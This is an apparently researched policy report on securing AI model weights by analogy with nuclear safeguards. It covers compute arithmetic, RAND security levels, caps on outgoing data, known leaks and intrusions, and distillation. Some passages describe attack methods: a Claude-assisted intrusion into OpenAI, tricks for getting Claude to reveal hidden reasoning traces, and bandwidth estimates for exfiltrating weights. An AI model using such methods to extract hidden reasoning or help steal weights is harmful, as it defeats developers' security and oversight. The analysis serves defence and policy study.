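Kemp gives some weight to norms. Nearly every state has promised by treaty not to build the bomb, and a leader who breaks the promise can expect condemnation. But governments with no interest in a bomb lose little by signing, so the treaty's long membership list does not show how many governments it dissuaded. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all signed and then cheated, though their signatures still gave inspectors a legal right to ask questions.

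Some states, including South Korea, gave way when threatened with sanctions. Counting only the cases where governments imposed sanctions leaves these states out and makes the record look poor, since Pakistan and North Korea went ahead regardless. Kemp thinks most governments would rather keep trade and good relations with the United States than pursue a weapon they do not urgently need.

Many states also lacked a strong motive, or lost it. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry and opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors in 1991. According to Kemp, most countries with centrifuge technology seem satisfied with the option of building a bomb later.

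No one has a convincing way to divide the credit between these causes, partly because they worked together. In South Korea, the supplier, the ally and the threat all played a part in the same episode. An ally can put pressure on a government only if it learns of the programme before the bomb exists, and making fissile material was slow and visible enough that allies usually had years to do so. Controls on material would probably have stopped few determined states on their own, but diplomacy would likely have failed more often without them.

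### Stolen and missing material

Safeguards are meant to detect governments diverting nuclear material. Each state is responsible for protecting its material from thieves, and Russia did this badly after the Soviet collapse. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of HEU in many portions, each too small to exceed the losses that the institute's accounts tolerated. The police caught him by chance when they arrested acquaintances of his for another theft. In 1994 a German police sting in Munich seized about 360 grams of plutonium from a Moscow flight, and Czech police found 2.7 kg of HEU in a parked car in Prague after a tip-off. Smaller seizures followed in Georgia and Moldova up to 2011, mostly through undercover buyers.

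In nearly all these cases no facility had reported the material missing, so the known seizures are weak evidence of how much thieves took in all. The seizures were small, however. The Prague uranium was about a tenth of a significant quantity, and no state or group is known to have made a bomb from stolen material. The most serious unexplained loss was in the United States, where in 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission could not account for around 90 kg of HEU at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Some officials suspected that it had gone to Israel, while others blamed poor accounting and residues in the plant, and the question is still open.

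### Does new technology weaken detection?

Allison and Herzog model what happens if tools that help a secret programme, such as 3D printing and AI models that replace scarce experts, improve faster than the tools for detecting it. They give each set of tools a score, starting with detection at 50 and the programme's tools at 20, and the chance of detection depends on the gap. They assume one secret attempt every twenty years on average, and at least a 10% chance of detecting any attempt.

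If the concealing side's score initially doubles every three years, the model gives a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt within a decade. If it doubles every seven months, the chance is 33%. Almost every attempt then escapes detection, as the assumed rate of attempts and the 10% floor on detection limit the chance to about 36%. If states also try more often once they see detection fall behind, the chance rises to 76%. Large early investments in detection almost remove the risk in the slow case but help much less in the fast one. The researchers chose the starting scores and growth rates, so the percentages show how the assumptions interact and are not forecasts. The model also limits how far concealment can improve, because even perfect advice cannot replace the physical work of enriching uranium.

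Iran has meanwhile been a practical test of detection. In early 2026 the IAEA used commercial satellite images to spot regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show whether any of the uranium had been moved. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council in October that remote monitoring had found no sign of rebuilding at the bombed sites, but that "nothing replaces access to the facilities", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

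## How much does it take to copy a finished model, and how much to run it?

Copying a finished model takes only the time to send a file, but running it is a continuing expense because every answer occupies chips and uses electricity. Mistral Large 4 is a good example of both because its developer, the French company Mistral, has published the weights and disclosed how many chips it used for training. The model is strong but not one of the best. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* lists the preview version at 38 on an index compiled by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

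### Sending the file

Mistral (2026) gives the model's size as 1.05 trillion parameters (weights). At one byte per parameter, the file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, common in data centres, would transfer it in 14 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, it would take 2.3 hours.

Real downloads rarely run at a connection's full speed, but they come close to these times. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, tells customers to expect the 675 GB file of the previous model, Mistral Large 3, to download in one to two hours, which is roughly 0.75 to 1.5 gigabits per second.

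Storing each number less precisely also makes the file smaller, and the model still works. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives the size of the version with four bits per parameter as about 610 GB. The parameters alone would take up 525 GB at four bits each, and the rest is probably scaling factors and parts of the network that Mistral keeps at higher precision. Another developer, Unsloth, has compressed the model to 233 GB, though nobody has published a measurement of how much ability it loses.

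### The chips needed for one copy

Mistral Large 4 is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into sub-networks called experts. It has 128 of them, and for each token (a word or piece of a word) it uses only four plus one that is always on, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The arithmetic for any one token therefore involves only about 52 billion parameters, or 5% of the total, but the model needs enough memory to hold all of them, since the next token may need the others.

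A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, or 141 GB per chip. The one-byte version would fit with 78 GB to spare, which is very tight because the server also has to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress. The four-bit version needs four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips. Lautier notes that no Apple computer has enough memory for it, although a Mac Studio with 512 GB could hold the more heavily compressed versions.

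The official model needs at least four chips to run, while Mistral used 3,800 to train it. A university department or a medium-sized company could afford four.

### What the training chips can do afterwards

Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Mistral's public service, for example, runs on the hardware that trained Mistral Large 4, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

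Let *N* be the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. To process one token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, or 2*N* operations. Training starts with the same 2*N*. The chips then work backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight, which takes about 4*N* more. This gives

training ≈ 6*ND*, and inference ≈ 2*N* per token

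Dividing the computation used to train a model on *D* tokens by the computation needed to produce one token of output gives 3*D*. The training computation could therefore produce about 3*D* tokens of output, whatever the model's size.

Suppose that *D* was 30 trillion, a plausible figure for a recent large model, and that training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The same cluster could then produce 90 trillion tokens in another 100 days:

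90 × 10¹² / 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 10.4 million tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second per copy, several times faster than most people read, that is about 208,000 copies. The 100-day training time is a cautious figure. Tom's Hardware reports that training took "roughly two months", and Lautier mentions three more weeks of training after the preview. If the cluster did the same work in 60 days, it must be faster, and the number of copies rises to about 350,000.

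A "copy" here means one stream of text, like one employee working on one job. If every eight chips held one set of weights, the cluster would hold 475 sets, and each would serve about 440 of the 208,000 copies at once.

Several simplifications flatter the figure:

- Chips are less efficient at writing than at training. In training they process long stretches of text at once, but they have to write an answer one token at a time, fetching weights from memory at every step. Mistral's prices are consistent with this. It charges three times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads, though the basic arithmetic is the same.
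- The calculation leaves out reading altogether. A model working through a large body of code may read ten tokens for each one it writes. If the chips had to process all of them afresh, the number of copies would fall to about 19,000. Storing earlier results avoids much of this work, and Mistral charges only a tenth of the normal price for input it has stored.
- The rule of 2*N* ignores the extra work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.
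- The developer would have to stop all research and keep every chip busy day and night.

On the other hand, inference can use less precise and faster arithmetic than training. NVIDIA claims that its GB200 NVL72 system, a rack of Grace Blackwell chips, produces over 5 million tokens per second per megawatt with Mistral Large 3, at 40 tokens per second for each user. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* puts the power of Mistral's cluster at about 10 megawatts. At NVIDIA's rate, adjusted for the new model's larger number of active parameters, the cluster would run about a million copies. NVIDIA's figure presumably comes from favourable conditions, so a range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand copies seems reasonable, depending on the work.

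The largest developers could run more copies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net that the biggest competitors use between several hundred thousand and a million chips. That is a rival's guess, but a developer with a hundred times Mistral's chips could run about 2 million copies even of a model ten times as demanding.

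Someone who downloads the same weights and has one server with eight of the same chips gets 8/3,800, or 1/475, of the cluster's output. The server could run about 440 copies at best, and probably fewer, because a large cluster can divide the work more efficiently. Twenty-five kilograms of U-235 is enough for about one bomb whoever holds it, but how much work someone can get from a file of weights depends on their chips.

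### What training and running cost

Renting 3,800 chips for 100 days costs about $36 million at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. This covers only the final training run. Developers usually spend several times as much on experiments and other research computing, as the figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai showed.

Four chips at the same rent cost $384 a day, or about $140,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of training. But one person running a single stream at 50 tokens per second would produce only 4.3 million tokens a day, and Mistral charges about $9 for that many on its own service. The private copy costs more than forty times as much because most of the server's capacity, which could serve hundreds of other streams, goes unused. Running one therefore makes sense for a small holder only if they have enough work to fill the server or a reason not to use a commercial service.

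Running a large service, however, can cost more than the model's final training. Serving customers on all 3,800 chips costs as much as that training after 100 days, and nearly four times as much after a year.

Prices for model output vary widely. In October 2026 OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, while Mistral now charges $2.10. The total price also depends on how many tokens a model uses. The preview of Mistral Large 4 used 200 million for the whole Artificial Analysis index, against a median of 81 million, which came to $1.13 per task at Mistral's original list price. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, matched its score for $0.07 per task, and the Chinese open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 for $0.13. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, since companies may sell at a loss or at a large profit, but these figures suggest that running costs can differ more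 than tenfold between two models of similar ability.

### Buying better answers with more inference

After a model is trained, its user can often get better answers by using more compute on each question, a practice known as *inference scaling*. The model may write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts from which a program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the compute involved is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run.

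Repeated attempts are the easiest method to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and a program can recognise a correct solution, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give over 99%. Repeated attempts help much more in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, than in essay writing. They don't help with a problem the model never solves. Attempts by the same model are also not really independent, because they tend to share the same mistakes.

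OpenAI made inference scaling prominent in September 2024 with o1, a model trained to reason at length. Its score on a difficult mathematics test kept rising as OpenAI increased the compute per question. Inference scaling had worked poorly on earlier models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes the change to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for results.

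Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the exchange between the two kinds of compute. Ten times as much inference often improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. As a single figure he uses

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

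A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷. The rule is only a rough guide, because it is based on studies from 2021 and 2023 and many methods stop helping after a few orders of magnitude more inference. Ord adds that developers were quickly finding ways to use more inference before the gains ran out.

### Does this make the weights less valuable?

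Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for inference. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that theft therefore saves a smaller share of the total cost if developers improve their models mainly by spending more on each answer. With a hundred times as much inference per answer, Mistral's cluster could do the work of about 2,000 copies instead of 208,000, and the single server could do the work of four.

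Suppose a model cost $36 million to train and costs $1 per task to run, and its developer wants the improvement that comes from a hundred times as much inference. By Ord's rule, about 25 times as much training compute (10¹·⁴ ≈ 25) would give the same improvement. The developer could use that compute to train a model five times as large on five times as much text. The larger model would cost about $5 per task to run.

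| | Improvement through training | Improvement through inference |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $900 million | $36 million |
| Running one task | $5 | $100 |
| Developer's total for a million tasks | $905 million | $136 million |
| Thief's total for a million tasks | $5 million | $100 million |
| Thief's total for a thousand tasks | $5,000 | $100,000 |

For a million tasks, inference scaling saves the developer most of the money and multiplies the thief's costs by twenty. Theft saves the thief $900 million in the first case and only $36 million in the second. A thief who wants to run a rival commercial service, or use a large artificial workforce for research, has much less to gain.

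The last row is less reassuring, because a thousand tasks cost $100,000, which a government or a well-funded criminal group can easily afford. Ord addresses this in a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), where he says only that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, and adds that it might increase some dangers. Someone looking for help with a chemical or biological weapon needs very good answers to a few questions. If extra inference can produce those answers, more models become good enough, including some that their developers guard less carefully or publish.

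His argument also assumes that training compute stays roughly level while the compute used to answer users' questions grows. But a developer can use the extra inference during training, and then the benefit ends up in the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program called the network thousands of times to look further ahead. The search made its play stronger but took much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the choices that the network and the search had made together, so that it played better even without search. Repeating the cycle improved it further. A thief who copied the final network would have got the benefit of all that searching without having to repeat it.

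Language-model developers do something similar when they train on solutions that an earlier model found using a lot of compute. According to press reports that Ord cites, xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model mostly attempts problems, so much of the compute is inference. A copy of the weights becomes more valuable as developers do more of this kind of training.

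Falling prices also weaken Ord's argument. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. If we assume that inference gets cheaper at the same rate, then after a little over three years a task could use a hundred times as much inference for the same cost. The holder of a large model can also make a model that is cheaper to run through *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on the large one's outputs. Small models can perform nearly as well as large ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half the parameters of GLM-5.3, scored 42 to the larger model's 45 at about an eighth of the cost per task.

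But cheap inference helps paying customers as much as thieves. Few people would steal a model like Mistral Large 4 to save money when OpenAI sells similar performance for $0.07 a task. Lower running costs restore a stolen model's value mainly if the thief cannot buy access, or if the model can do something that cheaper models cannot, an advantage that may not last long.

Some users do have trouble buying what they want. On one test of cyberattack skills, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% because they declined the tasks. Lample said customers had complained to Mistral about such restrictions on closed models, and he presented the new model as one they could own and use without limits. His colleague Pierre Stock added that nobody could easily cut off access to weights that had been copied across the internet. Both men were promoting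 their product, but having the weights does give users this independence, which Ord's comparison of training and inference costs leaves out.

Inference scaling may still reduce the temptation to steal the best models, but this is little comfort. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* argues that extra inference narrows the gap between closed and open-weight models. A malicious user with enough chips might then download an open-weight model and use more compute on each answer instead of stealing a closed one.

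## How well are model weights guarded, and have any been stolen?

A developer cannot keep its model weights locked away, because its chips must read them whenever they train or run the model. Staff and software must be able to use the weights without being able to take them away. Much of the discussion of how well developers manage this uses terms from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) classifies attacks, attackers and defences, drawing on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies.

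### RAND's five security levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which works through people

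Attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 attack methods, though not necessarily against AI companies. A developer has to defend against all nine categories of attack, since flawless software would not stop a disloyal employee.

RAND also sorts attacking operations into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the money, skill and infrastructure behind them. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a developer needs against the class with the same number. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

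| Level | What it should withstand | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Ordinary good practice and commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to the weights, and two independent layers of security |
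| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

RAND's classes describe operations, not countries. By its definitions, each leading state can mount more than 100 operations a year at OC4 but only a handful at OC5. A developer at SL4 might therefore be fairly safe from a foreign government until that government made stealing the developer's weights a top priority.

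All of this is expert judgement. RAND asked its specialists to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker against an average technology company. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably infeasible for any attacker below OC4. Most of the specialists commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they agreed much less about state attackers than about criminals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore closer to informed guesses than SL1 and SL2, which are fairly settled descriptions of good practice.

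RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It pointed out that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft had all suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

### The draft standard of 2026

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into draft requirements. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chip designs, because a company that waited for an emergency could not add them in time.

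The draft also describes an OC5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That maximum is about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, so a state that could steal the results would spend much less than it cost to produce them, though it would still need the chips to run the model.

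Security chiefs at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to following it. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Sella Nevo, listed first on RAND's 2024 study, had already called for a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

### What the developers aim for

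Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a standard called Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this standard as RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND puts those attackers in OC3, so the Google standard appears to fall between SL2 and SL3.

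Anthropic promised in 2023 to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model passed certain capability thresholds. When it rewrote this policy in February 2026, it said that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and cited RAND's verdict on SL5. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company kept its existing level of protection, ASL-3, for all its models, that this must now guard against insiders, and that its recommendation to the industry names RAND's SL4.

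As described, neither company's own standard is designed to stop a state's top-priority operation. A published standard is also only a statement of intent, and outsiders have little evidence of how well a company meets it. Some evidence came in July 2026, when three researchers from Hacktron, an Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude models while looking for flaws to report to OpenAI for a reward. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, they gained read access to OpenAI's main store of private code. People familiar with the company told reporters that the store holds many of its research secrets but probably not its weights. OpenAI found only "limited reads" and said it had fixed the problem.

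The intrusion took less than three days. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three hackers, said in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that he would have needed two to three months without Claude. He thinks many AI companies protect themselves poorly. He finds security flaws for a living, so he has an interest in saying this, but he had also just shown that he could break in.

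Hacktron never reached the weights, so the episode doesn't show where OpenAI falls on RAND's scale. But it suggests that a given score now requires stronger defences. RAND based its scores on the tools of 2024, and three people with a better model can now do work that once needed a larger team or much more time. A developer that leaves its defences unchanged becomes easier to steal from as attackers' software improves.

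### Leaks, intrusions and state theft

In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online for anyone to download. RAND calls the leak irreversible and counts one other possible case among the most capable models of their time. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had voluntarily given the weights to outsiders, so its own security could not prevent the leak.

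The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, are weak evidence of weight theft. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a criminal group took billing details and login secrets in an attack the company discovered on 6 October. On 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider and gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". The company has not said that this included weights. Notion, one of the customers affected, had used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

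Criminals can profit more easily by stealing customers' access to a model than by stealing its weights. Google's security staff call this "LLMjacking". The thieves use a company's credentials to run models at its expense, and sometimes resell the access. Unlike someone who steals weights, they don't need their own chips. Greig reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million before they cut the thieves off.

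Little is publicly known about states stealing the weights of frontier models. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French, says that only a few thefts of weights by anyone are known. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained far more about Chinese companies distilling their models, which does not require the weights.

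On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for details of every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their model weights, and of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights. Neither the five companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

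Even full answers would cover only the attempts the companies had noticed. Many national security specialists interviewed by RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims often have reasons to keep quiet, and advanced intruders commonly stay hidden for years. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that no state has stolen weights, though it doesn't suggest that one has.

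### Why a theft is hard to notice

When a kilogram of plutonium goes missing, inspectors can look for the shortfall. The same kind of accounting would not reveal a theft of model weights, because the thief copies the file and the developer still has the original.

Nuclear material accounting is imperfect too, and it missed Leonid Smirnov's small thefts of uranium at Podolsk. A precise enough measurement could have revealed that loss because the uranium was gone, whereas no inspection of an original weight file can reveal that somebody has copied it.

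To detect a theft of weights, the developer has to look for signs of copying in records of who opened the file and how much data left the building. An intruder with enough control over the system may be able to alter those records, so RAND's SL4 requires hardware to protect them. LLMjacking is easier to spot because the victim is billed for the computing time the thief uses.

Recovering stolen weights also achieves less than recovering stolen nuclear material. Once Czech police had seized the stolen uranium in Prague, nobody else could use it, whereas police who seize a disk of stolen weights cannot know whether other copies exist.

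### Caps on outgoing data

The size of the weights file helps defenders somewhat. A frontier model may take up a terabyte or more, while its written answers are tiny by comparison. If hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, a thief needs a long time to send out the whole file, even if nobody notices the theft.

For a file of *S* bits and a limit of *r* bits per second, the shortest possible time is

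*T* = *S*/*r*

A secret model the size of Mistral Large 4, at 8.4 × 10¹² bits, would take 14 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of 100 kilobits per second, copying it would take about two years and eight months. The version with four bits per parameter would take about a year and a half, and in either case the model might be out of date before the copying finished.

The same limit applies to legitimate answers. At about four bytes of text per token, 100 kilobits per second allows roughly 3,100 tokens per second, the output of about 60 copies of the model at 50 tokens per second each. A research group could run many more copies if most of their output stayed inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only the results, without the model's intermediate reasoning.

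A mass service needs more bandwidth than this. The 208,000 copies that Mistral's training cluster might run would produce about 330 megabits of text per second. A thief using all of that capacity could send the weights file in seven hours, while one using only 1% to avoid attention would need 29 days.

RAND's specialists argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely disrupted normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests each side could be right about a different use. Thiergart and colleagues focus on a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, where a tight limit is most practical. They accept that a company needs other controls if its legitimate output is not much smaller than the model.

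### Isolated networks and encrypted chips

In the SL5 draft, the developer does its research, training and internal work on a network with no connection to the outside world. That network contains *weight enclaves*, closed groups of machines that hold the weights and run any program that has to read them. Each enclave is in a single building, and the limit on outgoing data applies at the enclave's boundary.

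The buildings follow American government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have radio shielding, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. At least two people with the highest clearance must always be present. This makes it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone, but it also prevents engineers from working on the system from home or going in alone at night to fix a fault.

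Ordinary encryption protects model weights while they are stored or in transit, but the server has to decrypt them before use. *Confidential computing* protects them even from someone who has taken over the server, because the processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Before it receives any data, the processor can also use a built-in key to prove that it is a genuine chip running approved software.

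RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although it was not ready for regular use in 2024. It still falls short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and that the makers of such systems do not promise that they will withstand physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware where present methods are not enough. New security features take years to reach a finished chip, so developers have to persuade chip companies to include them long before the features are needed.

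The people who build the models lose the most productivity. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Every program must pass testing and receive a digital signature before it runs, which could slow researchers who are used to trying an idea and seeing the result within minutes. They can experiment more freely on the isolated network outside the enclave, but without direct access to the weights.

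Training one model at several sites would also become difficult. Chips constantly exchange updates to the weights during training, but the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so any transfer above the data limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues mention that sites might combine their updates once a day by carrying disks between them, but they call this speculative and say that training across several sites may prove infeasible under the rule.

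RAND's specialists disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number had to fall to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets researchers study a model without being able to copy it would make restricting access less disruptive. But it would do little to protect research ideas, which a person can pass on in a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

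The restrictions are easier to accept for running a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that developers could build now with proven technology. The design divides the data centre into separate parts and uses one-way data links. Operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

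## Can a model be imitated without taking its weights?

A developer can keep its weights secret, but it has to send answers to its customers, and anyone who collects enough of those answers can train another model on them. Nuclear regulators never faced a similar problem, because buying electricity from a reactor brings a household no closer to having plutonium.

Most distillation is routine. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a centre for technology and security research at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google distils its own large Gemini models to make the smaller ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

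### How a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The distiller sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to write the same text. For a question *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

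Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. *L* would be zero if every token had a probability of 1, so lowering *L* makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answer.

The teacher's own developer has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the probability of every possible next token, while outsiders who query a commercial language model usually get only the text. After "The capital of Australia is", the text shows only "Canberra", while the full probabilities also show that Sydney is a much likelier mistake than Lisbon. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) tested the value of this extra information on images of handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, a large network made 67 errors and a small one with ordinary training made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained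 to match the large one's probabilities.

They can partly make up for this by collecting *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before its final answer. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches the student almost nothing about how to reach it. The trace contains each step, including mistakes the teacher found and corrected. Anthropic calls such traces the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

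Developers often hide a model's reasoning traces or show only a summary, so distillers look for ways to get the full text. Some tell the model to repeat its reasoning character by character. One laboratory sent Claude 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

### How close the student gets

Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated the imitation models as competitive with ChatGPT. On standard tests, though, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT in tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. They reproduced ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its knowledge. Imitating one narrow skill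 worked much better, and starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

Imitation worked far better in later work that used reasoning traces. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes generating about 800,000 examples, mostly with its reasoning model R1, and training smaller models on them. It also trained one of these models by reinforcement learning alone.

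| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Model with 32 billion parameters, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The larger student came within ten points of a teacher about twenty times its size, and did much better than the same base model without a teacher. The smaller student fell far behind, so good data could not make up for its lack of capacity. The conditions were favourable because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could read all its reasoning.

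Imitation sometimes takes very little data. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. Its score on a competition mathematics test rose from about 27% to 50%. A thousand examples cannot teach much mathematics, so the base model must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed, and training on the traces got it to work through a problem at length.

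Reasoning habits and narrow skills therefore transfer well if the student is already strong, but broad knowledge transfers badly. Safeguards may not transfer at all. A training set of thousands of programming answers contains few examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request, and the student's developer may leave those out.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The paper described networks of resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and replaced each account Anthropic banned. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and to grade answers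 for reinforcement learning.

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. It said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In September it raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together.

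The table gives Anthropic's figures for each company. The September figures are those reported in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February |
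| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

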